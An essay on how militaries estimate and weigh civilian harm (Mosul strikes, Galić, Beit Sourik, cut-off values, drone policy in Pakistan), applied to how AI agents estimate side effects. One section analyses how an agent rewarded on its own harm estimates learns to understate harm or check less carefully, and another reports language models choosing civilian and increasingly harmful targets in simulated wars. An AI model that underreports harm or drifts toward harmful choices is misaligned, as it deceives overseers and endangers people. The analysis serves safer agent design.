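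Khan, a journalist, obtained 1,311 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. In these records, analysts repeatedly treat ordinary behaviour as evidence for what they already believed. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), an article Khan co-wrote, examines a 2015 strike on two homes in Mosul that killed four civilians. Analysts had seen up to seven men outside, some of them opening and closing a gate for cars, and took this as a sign that Islamic State controlled who entered. They saw no weapons. In its review, the military reasoned that the absence of visible weapons would not have seemed unusual, because the group's fighters kept their weapons hidden. By that reasoning, the absence did not count against the identification, even though seeing a weapon would have confirmed it.

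Not all the records support McNeal's 70%. *"Mistakes" in War* reports that misidentification played a part in only 4% of the cases in which the military accepted that civilians had probably been killed or injured. At the sites reporters investigated on the ground, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In more than half of the cases the military accepted, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the weapon was on its way.

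McNeal counted only pre-planned operations that followed the method, whereas Khan's records also cover strikes arranged quickly during battles, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The military may also be slow to recognise its own misidentifications, which would help explain why the figure rose when reporters visited the sites. Misidentification is probably the deadliest source of error even where it is not the most common, because it can leave a building full of people out of a casualty estimate, while an unexpected passer-by adds only one or two casualties.

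### Checking predictions against incomplete counts

McNeal's figure of less than 1% also depends on how reliably the military discovers civilian deaths. At the time of Khan's investigation, the military's official count of civilian deaths from the air campaign in Iraq and Syria was 1,417. Khan visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted as credible and about three dozen others, and found hundreds of deaths missing from the count. Officials had often dismissed reports because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too brief to be conclusive. They had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

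An undercount makes a poor prediction look accurate, as when analysts expect no casualties, ten people die and the military records none. Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, which the military analyst Larry Lewis co-wrote in 2018, objects that nobody had tested the formal method by comparing its estimates with what happened in operations. It also describes a vicious cycle in which the military counts too few deaths after strikes, commanders then underestimate the harm their strikes do, and the next estimates are likely to be too low as well.

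The 2015 instruction draws on weapons tests and combat observations, from which analysts may learn a good deal about how far fragments fly. Those data don't show whether the predicted number of people was in the building. The comparison Lewis wants would test both predictions together, and he points out that it might also reveal cases in which the method overestimates casualties. Correcting those overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act.

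According to Defense Daily, the Defense Department answers that its process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. It sees no need for statistics on how effective its software tools are in operations. That answer would be more persuasive if the department published how often its casualty estimates were right.

Better predictions may not reduce the total harm either. Lewis told Khan that the military had used its more precise weapons to attack in places it would once have avoided, such as city streets, rather than to lower the risk to civilians.

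### Harm that arrives later or elsewhere

A hazard area covers harm near the target soon after the explosion, but an attack can also harm people much later or far away. Gillard's *Some Reflections on the "Incidental Harm" Side of Proportionality Assessments* describes several ways this happens. An unexploded bomblet may injure somebody months later, or a toxic weapon may cause lasting disease. Patients may die because a damaged hospital can't treat them. In a longer chain, an attack cuts the electricity supply, the water purification plant stops working, and people fall ill from dirty water.

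Lawyers disagree about how much of this harm an attacker must consider. Additional Protocol I requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but sets no such limit on the harm, which only has to be expected. Gillard therefore finds no basis for excluding harm merely because it happens later or somewhere else. Some experts have reservations because so much can happen between the attack and the harm. The danger from unexploded bomblets, for example, depends on when civilians return, whether anyone clears the area and whether people heed warnings. Gillard replies that these uncertainties make the harm harder to foresee but do not justify leaving it out altogether.

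One way to apply that view is to weight distant harm by its probability. Suppose a strike on a power station would have a 50% chance of stopping the water plant, a stopped plant would have a 20% chance of causing an outbreak, and an outbreak would kill 100 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. Under a rule that excluded indirect harm, the figure would be zero. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, and each extra link in the chain requires another guess.

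Gillard adds that attackers must assess military advantage and civilian harm over the same period. A commander who counts the advantage of keeping enemy soldiers out of an area for months with unexploded bomblets must also count the civilians those bomblets may injure during those months.

The American method includes some knock-on effects. If a strike could release toxic chemicals or burst a dam, specialist agencies estimate the casualties from the plume or flood, and the analyst adds them to the total. The formula omits other effects. For instance, the method protects power lines that serve civilians, but it counts casualties by multiplying floor area by occupancy, so it would not count a patient who died in a distant hospital because the power failed.

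### Estimating an agent's side effects

An AI agent can check for side effects in stages, as analysts do for attacks. Suppose a company asks its agent to remove an old sales database. The agent could first list everything its permitted commands might affect. If the database is an isolated test copy, the agent will find nothing that matters to anyone else and can go ahead. Otherwise, it could look at what a particular command would change, then try that command on a copy, and finally estimate how many people would lose something they need. It would stop at the first stage that showed no possible harm. Most routine jobs would need only the first check, so the agent could spend its effort on the risky ones.

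Two features of the American method make this arrangement safer. The early stages overestimate the danger, so a mistake there usually leads to more checking rather than more damage. Clearance covers only the method the analyst assessed. If an agent has checked a command that deletes one table, it cannot rely on that check to delete the whole database when the command fails.

The agent's first check, however, must follow the links between systems, such as which programs read the data and who receives their results, because distance is not a measure of danger. A report on another server may depend on the sales database, while an unrelated folder next to the database is safe. Knock-on effects, which soldiers can treat as a complication, may be most of the harm an agent does, since deleting a file seldom hurts anyone until somebody needs it. Records of past use can supply some of the probabilities,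 though they will miss a report that runs only once a year.

An agent should assume that a file with no known owner belongs to somebody, much as analysts assume that a building is inhabited. But rounding up every small risk would stop an agent that performs thousands of actions. If each of 1,000 deletions has a 1% chance of losing something useful, the expected loss is 10 files. Rounding each risk up to a whole file before adding them gives 1,000, and rounding each to the nearest whole number gives zero. The agent should add the risks first and then round up the total, as analysts do at level 5.

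An estimate of an agent's side effects can become outdated within seconds. If the agent checks that nobody is using a folder and deletes it ten minutes later, a colleague may have saved a new file there in the meantime. The agent should repeat the check immediately before any step it cannot undo. Unlike a commander, it can also often prevent changes by locking the folder while it checks and deletes.

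Most of all, the agent needs to be sure it has the right target. If two databases have similar names and the agent picks the one still in use, every later estimate may be wrong, because the agent will treat live records as data the company wanted deleted. A second program, or a person, should confirm the target without seeing the agent's reasoning. The agent should also state beforehand what would show that it was mistaken, such as a login in the past month. Otherwise, it could explain away the login as automatic, much as the reviewers in Mosul explained away the absence of weapons.

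### When low estimates earn a reward

Military analysts may feel pressure to produce a low estimate of harm, but a separate technical group supplies their reference tables, and those tables do not change when a low estimate gets a strike approved. A learning agent, however, can change in response to which of its estimates are approved. If its training rewards low estimates, it has an incentive to understate harm, whether or not it causes less.

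Suppose a designer takes the impact penalty of Krakovna and colleagues but replaces the measured distance with e, the agent's own estimate of the harm:

total reward = r − β · e

Suppose the weight β on harm is 2. A quick method earns 10 points for the task and does 6 units of harm, while a careful method earns 8 points and does 1 unit. With accurate estimates, the quick method scores 10 − 12 = −2 and the careful one scores 8 − 2 = 6, so the agent chooses the careful method. If the agent learns to estimate the quick method's harm at 0.5, that method scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the agent chooses it instead. Further training then strengthens both the low estimate and the harmful choice.

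This could happen without the agent misreporting anything, if it learns to look less carefully. An agent that never checks who uses a database will find no users, just as a few seconds of video may show no civilians. When a check is missing, the estimate of harm should therefore be high rather than zero.

Rewarding accuracy as well helps less than it might seem to. Let h be the harm that somebody measures afterwards, and suppose the designer also subtracts γ · (e − h)², where γ is the weight on accuracy. For a given action, the total reward is highest when

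e = h − β / (2γ)

With β at 2 and γ at 0.5, the agent still scores best by giving an estimate 2 units too low. A larger γ shrinks the bias but never removes it. The designer can remove it by applying the main penalty to the measured harm h instead of the estimate e, because the agent then gains nothing from an estimate that differs from h.

That solution depends on measuring the harm well, and the air strike records show how difficult this can be. If an agent destroys ten useful files and their owners notice only four losses, training on complaints teaches it to predict four and to prefer damage that nobody notices. The designer needs a measurement that does not rely on complaints, such as comparing the system before and after the task.

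A separate estimator that the agent cannot alter removes the direct incentive to understate harm, but the agent can still exploit the estimator's errors by accident. Suppose ten plans would each do 10 units of harm, and the estimator is equally likely to be 4 units too high or 4 too low on each. At least one plan will almost certainly get an estimate of 6, and an agent looking for the least harmful plan will choose it. The estimator is right on average across the plans but too low for the one the agent carries out. A second estimator whose errors are unrelated to the first one's would average 10 for that plan, so the agent should get an estimate from it before acting.

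## Weighing the remaining harm against the gain

Under the proportionality rule, a commander has to compare the harm that remains after all feasible precautions with what the attack would gain, and call off the attack if the harm is excessive. An estimate of 13 civilian casualties is therefore not enough to decide whether to attack. That many casualties might be acceptable if the target is a missile about to hit a city, but hardly if it is one parked lorry. Lawyers agree far more about the wording of the rule than about which attacks it forbids.

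### The wording of the rule

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I compares "expected" harm with "anticipated" advantage, so the test depends on forecasts. An attack can break the rule even if, by luck, nobody dies, and may comply with it even if an unforeseeable accident kills many people.

The advantage must also be "concrete and direct". The commander may count the destruction of shells that the enemy would have fired this week, but not a vague hope of discouraging the enemy's leaders.

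The test is whether the harm is "excessive" compared with the gain, a standard Gillard describes as wide but not indeterminate. The term is relative, so two deaths can be excessive if the target has little military value.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a stricter standard for criminal guilt. The attacker must have known that the harm would be "clearly excessive", and the court compares that harm with the "overall" military advantage. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE suggests that the wording reflects a concern about how much collateral damage should lead to punishment. Gillard warns against reading these limits into the Protocol, whose prohibition is broader. An attack can therefore be unlawful without anyone being guilty of a crime. Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, notes that in 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for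 senior Russian defence officials on grounds that included excessive incidental harm.

### What a reasonable commander would have expected

Someone who reviews an attack afterwards knows how many people died, but the commander had only a forecast. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) addressed this difference in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years, and the judges convicted him over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians.

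They asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. This standard is stricter than the honest belief that the Hostage tribunal accepted, because a commander who ignores available reports cannot rely on his ignorance. It also protects a commander who checked carefully and was still wrong. A conviction requires proof that the commander launched the attack wilfully, knowing the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely.

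According to the tribunal's summary of *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (ICTY, 2003), half the victims of one shelling were soldiers. The judges still found that the attackers must have expected excessive harm to civilians. The proportion of soldiers among the victims therefore does not settle whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

Nasu argues that commanders and outside reviewers increasingly reach different conclusions about the same conduct. Armies turn the law into guidelines and teach them in advance so that soldiers can follow them almost by reflex. Courts and commissions work backwards from the effects of an attack, with limited access to what the commander saw. Reviewing an AI agent's conduct should be easier if its developer keeps a full log, because reviewers can then see which files and messages the agent had read when it acted.

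### A ceiling with an unstated weight

The rule has a simple mathematical form. As before, let g(a) be the chance that an act a achieves the objective, h(a) its expected harm, and v the amount of harm that certain success would justify. If g(0) is the chance of success from doing nothing, an attack is proportionate when

h(a) ≤ v · [g(a) − g(0)]

This is the marginal test of necessity when the alternative is to do nothing, which is assumed to cause no harm. Suppose an ammunition depot has a 0.1 chance of going out of use without an attack, because the enemy may move it, and that v is 20 civilian deaths.

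| Attack | Chance of success | Expected deaths | Ceiling | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb by day | 0.9 | 12 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | Yes |
| Bomb at night | 0.9 | 5 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | Yes |
| Shell from a distance | 0.5 | 9 | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | No |

The shelling would kill fewer people than the daytime bombing, but it fails the proportionality test because it achieves much less. Both bombing raids are under the ceiling, but the commander must still choose the night raid if it is feasible, because he also has a duty to minimise harm. He may not treat the ceiling as a number of deaths he is free to cause. In *Galić*, the judges said that the basic duty to spare civilians as far as possible must guide an attacker who is considering proportionality.

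The number v combines a judgement of how much the depot matters militarily with a judgement of how many civilian deaths each unit of military value can justify. Two officers may agree that the depot is worth 10 units, but if one accepts two deaths per unit and the other accepts half a death, their values of v are 20 and 5. If v is 5, the ceiling for the night raid is 4 and the raid is unlawful.

No treaty assigns numerical values to military advantage or civilian harm. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign listed their relative values among the questions the proportionality rule leaves unresolved. It also asked what to include in the totals, and over what time and area to measure them. Military value depends heavily on circumstances, since the same depot matters more on the eve of an offensive than after a ceasefire. A published figure would help an unscrupulous enemy, who could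 work out how many civilians to keep beside a target to make attacking it unlawful.

Lawyers also cannot easily infer how to weigh harm against gain from what armies do. Gillard found that military manuals mostly repeat the treaty's words or give examples too extreme to be useful. Armies often classify the details of real attacks. Many also follow policies stricter than the law, so they may cancel a strike that the law would allow.

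### Two routes for a barrier

Judges sometimes have to make the comparison anyway. The Supreme Court of Israel's *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004) is the separation barrier judgment that Luban uses in his argument about necessity. By April 2004, the conflict that began in September 2000 had killed 900 Israelis and many Palestinians. The government decided to build a barrier to keep attackers out of Israel. Palestinian villagers northwest of Jerusalem challenged about 40 kilometres of it, much of which would separate them from their fields. The case concerned the law of occupation rather than an attack, but the court similarly had to weigh security against harm.

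The court applied three tests like those in *Oakes*: rational connection, least harm, and harm in proportion to benefit. It described two ways to apply the third test. The absolute version compares the whole benefit of a measure with all the harm it does. The relative version compares the measure with an alternative that achieves slightly less, and the measure fails if the alternative would prevent much of the harm.

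More than ten kilometres of the barrier's route went around Jebel Muktam, a ridge above Route 443, a major road to Jerusalem. The military commander wanted the ridge inside the barrier so that his forces would hold the high ground and the road would be harder to attack. The Council for Peace and Security, whose experts included reserve generals, said that light weapons on the ridge could not hit the road effectively and proposed moving the barrier three kilometres south.

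The two sides also disputed the harm. Residents of the village of Beit Anan expected to lose 18,000 trees and access to 6,000 dunams of cultivated land (a dunam is 1,000 square metres). The commander's figures were 3,500 trees and 1,245 dunams. The court considered the damage great even by his figures. The ridge route would separate more than 13,000 farmers from land they lived off, and they would need permits to pass through two gates that opened only in the daytime.

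The judges gave special weight to the commander's military opinion because he was responsible for security. They therefore accepted that no other route gave as much security with less harm, and his route passed the first two tests. It failed the third because they found the security gap between the routes "minute" compared with the difference in harm. They treated proportionality as a legal question, on which they, not the commander, were the experts. They annulled the orders for the ridge and most of the others along the 40 kilometres, and upheld one order, which the parties had hardly disputed.

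The relative version is useful because it doesn't require the judges to state v. Suppose the ridge route added 2 percentage points to the chance of stopping an attacker and cut off 13,000 more farmers than the alternative. It would then be proportionate only if certain success justified cutting off 13,000 ÷ 0.02 = 650,000 farmers. The judges could reject the route without deciding on the right number, as long as they were sure it was below 650,000.

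The court had no such percentage, however. It accepted the commander's opinion that his route was safer, but decided for itself that the route was only slightly safer, which is partly a military question too. It also acknowledged that several solutions may fall within a "zone of proportionality", and left the commander to choose a new route. The relative version works best when someone has already worked out a less harmful alternative, as in this case.

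### How far experts agree

The three judges in *Beit Sourik* were unanimous, but they had heard the same evidence and could discuss it. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether experts answering separately would reach similar conclusions. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* gives the samples:

| Group | Number | Where from |
|---|---|---|
| Academic experts in the law and ethics of war | 289 | 11 countries |
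| Military officers | 234 | United States and Israel |
| Members of the public | 960 | United States |

The participants judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios. De Wijze and colleagues then assessed whether the experts converged in their answers, responded to the factors that ought to matter, and resisted bias.

Unlike the public, the academics and officers responded to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts reached reasonable agreement on the cases. They understood how harm and gain should enter the formula, but disagreed about v. The Israel Democracy Institute also reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers, with Israeli officers tolerating fewer civilian casualties than American officers.

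A short scenario may exaggerate the disagreement. In an exchange on Just Security about a different survey, of the public, three legal scholars objected that its scenarios lacked context and asked people to judge outcomes instead of expectations. Lack of context could be a problem here too, because experts who fill the gaps differently will give different answers. But commanders also have to fill gaps, often with less time, so more context might not bring their judgments much closer together.

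Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes that the law should focus on how an army makes its decision and how it investigates the harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article about the experiment, treats the wide disagreement as a serious reason to doubt that experts can give practical guidance. Cohen's advice is sensible, but however careful the process is, somebody must still decide whether 12 deaths are too many.

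The result should also worry anyone who wants to train an agent on expert judgements, because averaging the answers would produce a precise value of v that depended on who was asked. A panel of American officers would teach the agent to accept more civilian deaths than an Israeli panel would.

### Language models choosing targets

Researchers have begun to test how language models make similar choices. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts with three models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1). In each run, one model played all six countries over 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Only the scenario's setting varied between runs. It was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

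The list included five military targets, five dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty value, the average number of casualties in three real attacks from the past decade. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The last two columns of the table show the average value of the dual-use and civilian strikes that each model chose.

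| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Average value, turns 1–4 | Average value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models chose some civilian targets and turned to more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. The setting made little consistent difference. The models differed mainly in the share of runs that included any civilian strikes. Dividing each model's average number of civilian strikes by that share gives about five per affected run for all three. Perhaps one such strike led the other countries to retaliate in kind, although the averages alone are not enough to establish that.

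Choosing a hospital or a refugee camp from a list breaks the rule of distinction, so those results don't measure how the models weigh harm against advantage. The dual-use strikes are more relevant to that question, but Drinkall did not score the military advantage of any strike. A value of 30 for a railway station might be excessive or acceptable depending on what was moving through the station. The test therefore measures how much harm the models tolerated, but not whether that harm was proportionate.

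Drinkall also points out that half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that nobody ran the same scenario with human players. The three models are no longer current, so their exact rates are a poor guide to how newer models would behave. The rise over time is still worth testing for, because a single-question test would miss it. Drinkall contrasts the simulation with a 2025 test by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and checked whether they refused. A model could refuse every such order and still drift towards more harmful targets over a long conflict.

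A better test of proportionality would give a model pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, such as the number of residents or the importance of the target. Researchers could then check whether its answers change in the right direction, as the experts' answers did, and estimate v from those answers.

### Whether harm and advantage share a scale

Some critics doubt that anyone can properly compare civilian lives with military advantage, because the two have no common unit. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* calls the standard "singularly subjective and indeterminate". Disagreement among experts seems to support this view.

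But people can often rank things without a common unit. Just Security cites an example from military manuals, in which bombing a single fuel tanker deep inside a crowded city would do excessive harm. Suppose reasonable people put v for the ammunition depot anywhere between 5 and 50 deaths. A bombing raid that raises the chance of success by 0.8 then has a ceiling between 4 and 40 deaths. All of them would accept a raid expected to kill two people and reject one expected to kill sixty, but they would disagree about one expected to kill twelve. The experiment's results fit this picture better than complete indeterminacy, since the experts did respond to the right factors.

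Every decision also implies a bound on the weight v, even if nobody states it. A commander who accepts 12 deaths for a gain of 0.8 has treated v as at least 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15. If he refuses an equally useful raid the next week because it would kill six people, he has treated v as less than 7.5 and has to explain what changed. Comparing decisions this way can expose inconsistency but cannot show which decision was right.

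An agent's harms and gains are often easier to compare than a commander's. If an agent deletes a report that takes four hours to rewrite, and the deletion saves ten hours of other work, both the harm and the gain can be measured in hours. Harm involving a family's only photographs or a patient's private records cannot be measured this way. Assigning hours to such losses would make the comparison look precise without making it more accurate, and the agent should not decide for itself how much weight they get.

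### People who have done nothing

Another objection would remain even if everyone agreed on v. The residents of a block of flats have not threatened anybody, so they have done nothing to lose their protection against being killed. It is hard to see how an advantage to someone else could make their deaths acceptable.

Civilians never lose their protection under the proportionality rule. In *Galić*, the ICTY rejected earlier rulings that described the crime as targeting civilians "when not justified by military necessity", because the ban on targeting civilians has no such exception. The attacker must also follow the rules on distinction and proportionality even when the enemy violates its own duties, for example by failing to move civilians away from its depots.

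People usually defend accepting incidental deaths by arguing that a complete ban would make it almost impossible to fight in towns, even to stop an invasion. This explains why states accepted the rule, but it gives the residents little reason to accept it, particularly if they gain nothing from the attack. This objection strongly supports a low value of v, and it also suggests that people who suffer justified harm should get something in return. In *Beit Sourik*, the judges said the commander had to try to find replacement land for the farmers and could offer money only if there was none.

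For AI agents, the objection supports separating the principal's losses from everyone else's. A company can decide that a quick repair is worth losing 30 of its own files, but it has no authority to decide this about its customers' files, and a value of v chosen for its own convenience should not apply to them. The agent should normally get the customers' agreement or choose a method that lets it restore what they lose. It can do this more often than an army can, since many files have copies and the work is rarely urgent enough to justify harming other people.

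### Many small harms

EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the proportionality rule applies to one specific attack at a time. Thousands of acts could each pass such a test and still do excessive harm together. This matters more for an AI agent than for a commander, because a company may run many copies of an agent at once, and each copy may have no information about what the others are doing.

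If harms and gains simply add up, any number of acts that each satisfy h ≤ v · g also satisfy it in total. The test goes wrong when the same gain is counted for several acts, or when harms are worse in combination than they are separately.

Suppose a company wants its computing bill below a certain limit and would accept losing 50 hours of staff time to get there. Switching off five servers would be enough, and each shutdown loses the staff two hours. Two hundred copies of an agent see that the bill is too high, and each switches off a different server. Each copy reasons that its shutdown provides a fifth of the needed saving, which would justify losing 10 hours, and loses the staff two. Together, the shutdowns lose the staff 400 hours for a saving that justified losing 50.

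Harms can combine in a similar way. If a file has three backups and three copies of an agent each delete one, each agent can truthfully say that two other backups existed when it checked. Each deletion seems to do almost no harm, but together they leave the file with no backups.

The judges in *Beit Sourik* allowed for this possibility. They examined the orders one by one and then considered the whole 40 kilometres, which affected 35,000 people and separated eight villages from more than 30,000 dunams of land. They noted that the barrier would also disrupt the villagers' links with nearby towns. The village of Beit Sourik itself would have had the barrier on three sides, which the court called a "chokehold". A fence on only one side would have been much less serious. Most of the orders had already failed separately, so considering the whole route did not change the result, but it let the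 judges count damage they could have missed by reviewing one section at a time.

For n copies of an agent, the corresponding test is

H(n) ≤ v · G(n)

where H(n) is their combined harm and G(n) their combined gain over doing nothing. In the example of the servers, the gain is complete after five shutdowns, so H(200) is 400 hours while v · G(200) is still 50. A copy can also avoid the mistake by asking what its own act would add to what the others have already done. The sixth shutdown would add two hours of harm and no gain, so it fails. For this to work, the copies need a shared record, and each must reserve its action there before acting. Otherwise all 200 could check the record at the same moment and find it empty.

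Looking only at the total creates a different problem, because a large gain from one act can hide pointless harm from another. If an agent saves a company 1,000 hours by repairing its payroll system, then needlessly deletes a report that took 40 hours to write, the total still shows a large gain. Lawyers face a similar difficulty when they decide how many strikes to treat as one attack. An agent should therefore test each act as well as the total. Deleting the report has to be worth 40 hours by itself, and the combined harm of all the copies has to stay below the ceiling.

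## Setting limits, referring decisions upward and checking results

Experts disagree about how much civilian harm a target justifies, so the outcome of a proportionality test can depend on who applies it. To reduce this dependence, armies decide before an operation which places nobody may attack and when a commander must refer the decision to a superior. They can also compare predictions with results afterwards, although the US record on this is poor.

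### Places nobody may attack

A no-strike list names places that forces may not target, usually because the law of armed conflict protects them. The 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides these places into two categories. The more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams that could flood civilian areas. The other includes homes, markets, food stores and civilian power supplies. The regional commander approves the list, and forces must check each target against the latest version before attacking.

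The list does not prevent an attack on an ammunition depot next to a listed school, but damage to the school would still count as incidental harm. An unlisted school is still a civilian object, because being left off the list does not make anything a lawful target.

Adding a place to the list is easier than removing one. Other government departments and allied forces can nominate places, and a command may add a place at risk before verifying it. When a listed place loses its protection through military use, normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may change its status. The command must record the time and the reason, and move the place to a target list before anyone attacks it. Hospitals have extra protection under the Geneva Conventions, which require a warning first and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply.

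Forces may strike a site without first changing the list if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from it. An army could hardly do without these exceptions, but they remove a check when people have the least time to notice a mistake.

A school regains its protection once it stops contributing to military action, but the database won't show this until somebody updates it. The Joint Chiefs recommend periodic reviews. If a former school shows no sign of returning to its old function within 12 months, they advise commands to have the protected entry deleted and keep only the target entry. Analysts should still keep the place under review, because otherwise a reopened school could remain on a target list.

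A separate list covers restricted targets, which are lawful to attack but may be attacked only in certain ways or with a particular person's approval. For instance, a commander might forbid bombing a communications centre because intelligence officers are listening to it.

### Who may approve an attack

Under the 2015 instruction, the president or the defence secretary could set the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander had to refer an attack upward. If neither did, regional commanders could set their own. The value determined who could approve an attack, but an attack below it could still be unlawful. If the value was 10 and a strike on one parked lorry would probably kill three civilians, the local commander had the authority to decide but should have refused.

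Defense Daily traces the practice to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. A drone crew saw the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leave his house with four others. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida took them for civilians, and the general in charge had to let Omar go. A few months later, the command running the war held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. According to Gersten, the aim was to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders, which suggests the numbers began partly as a way to give commanders more freedom.

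Most armies keep their figures secret, so the public ones come from former officers, scholars and journalists. Major Scott Adams gave a figure for Afghanistan in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2017. Yuval Abraham reported figures for Gaza in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on unnamed Israeli military sources.

| Campaign | Target | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Not specified | 30 | Defense Daily |
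| Afghanistan, 2009 | Not specified | 1 | Adams |
| Islamic State, until late 2016 | Most targets | 0 | Defense Daily |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Junior Hamas members | 15 to 20 | Abraham |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Senior Hamas members | Up to 100, and 300 in one case | Abraham |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the value depends on the target as well as the war. Gersten says that low-level commanders usually had a value of zero, while Osama bin Laden had a value of 30.

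Referring a decision upward did not guarantee a second judgement. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin to ask for a value of 15. He says Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. We cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether Austin's review added little or Gersten asked only when the case was strong. Having to wake a general may have discouraged weaker requests.

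The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found them "either effective or useful".

### Near certainty in Pakistan

A cut-off value limits the number of casualties an officer may accept without higher approval. In the early 2010s, the Obama administration adopted a different kind of limit for drone strikes outside declared war zones by requiring "near certainty" that no civilian would be harmed. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of killing five civilians and otherwise kills none. The expected number of deaths is 0.5, which is below a cut-off value of one, but a 90% chance of harming nobody does not meet the "near certainty" standard.

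Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, tested whether this standard reduced civilian deaths in Pakistan. They used strike records that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism compiled from news reports and official statements. Obama announced the policy in May 2013, but officials told the researchers that it had come into use 18 to 30 months earlier. The researchers used July 2011 as the start date because a statistical search for abrupt changes in the data pointed to that month.

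They fitted one trend line to monthly civilian deaths before July 2011 and another to deaths afterwards. At that date, the second line was lower by about 12 deaths a month. A gradual improvement, such as better cameras, is less likely to explain a sudden drop. The number of strikes, the deaths of fighters and the weather did not change in a similar way at that date.

| Monthly average | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
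|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Share of the dead who were not civilians | 69% | 95% |

Fewer strikes cannot explain the whole decline in civilian deaths. Before the change, each strike killed about 2.3 civilians on average. At that rate, the reduced number of strikes would still have killed about 7.3 civilians a month, but the actual average was 1.7.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. By the researchers' most cautious method, a drop this large would appear about 7% of the time if nothing had changed, or 14% of the time with a wider window of 48 months. The researchers also chose the date partly by searching the same data for a break, which makes a large drop more likely to appear. Raman and colleagues found no significant jump when they looked at individual strikes instead of months, and they had no suitable data from another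 country for comparison. By July 2011, strikes had already killed many of the most dangerous leaders, and commanders may have had more time to wait with the remaining targets.

The study also can't isolate the effect of the phrase "near certainty", because the new policy changed other things at the same time. Officials had to show that the target posed a continuing, imminent threat, that capture was not feasible and that they had almost certainly identified the right person. Commanders paid more attention to damage estimates, and lawyers examined cases more closely. The policy as a whole probably saved many lives, but nobody can say how many it would have saved with a looser standard and the same reviews.

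### Discipline or quota

Supporters of cut-off values argue that setting a number forces commanders to think about civilians. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that without a number or something like it, nothing makes officers discuss how much harm is acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, said that harm falls when senior leaders set a value of one or five. The Pakistan results are consistent with this view, though they come from a package of rules, not a cut-off value alone.

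Some officers object to strict limits because caution can itself cause harm. David Deptula, a retired air force general, argues that a value of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Caution can also endanger soldiers. Raman and colleagues recall that General Stanley McChrystal proposed a medal for "courageous restraint" in Afghanistan. By their account, the initiative soon failed because saving more civilians meant losing more American troops.

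A limit's usefulness also depends on the accuracy of the estimate a commander compares with it. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon, says planners in Iraq in 2003 used old census figures. In the 2017 Mosul strike, officers expected few civilians in the building, so a cut-off value might not have made them refer the attack upward.

Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, objects to turning legal and moral judgements into figures or statistical models, a habit the article calls "quantification logics". Dorsey traces this habit back to the Vietnam War, when American officials scored villages on enemy presence and government control using subjective and sometimes manipulated data.

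One of Dorsey's concerns is anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers against the first one seen. Suppose an attack would kill 12 residents. A commander with no cut-off value might look for a way to spare them all, but one with a cut-off of 20 may see 12 as low and stop looking. The commander then treats the number like a quota and neglects feasible precautions.

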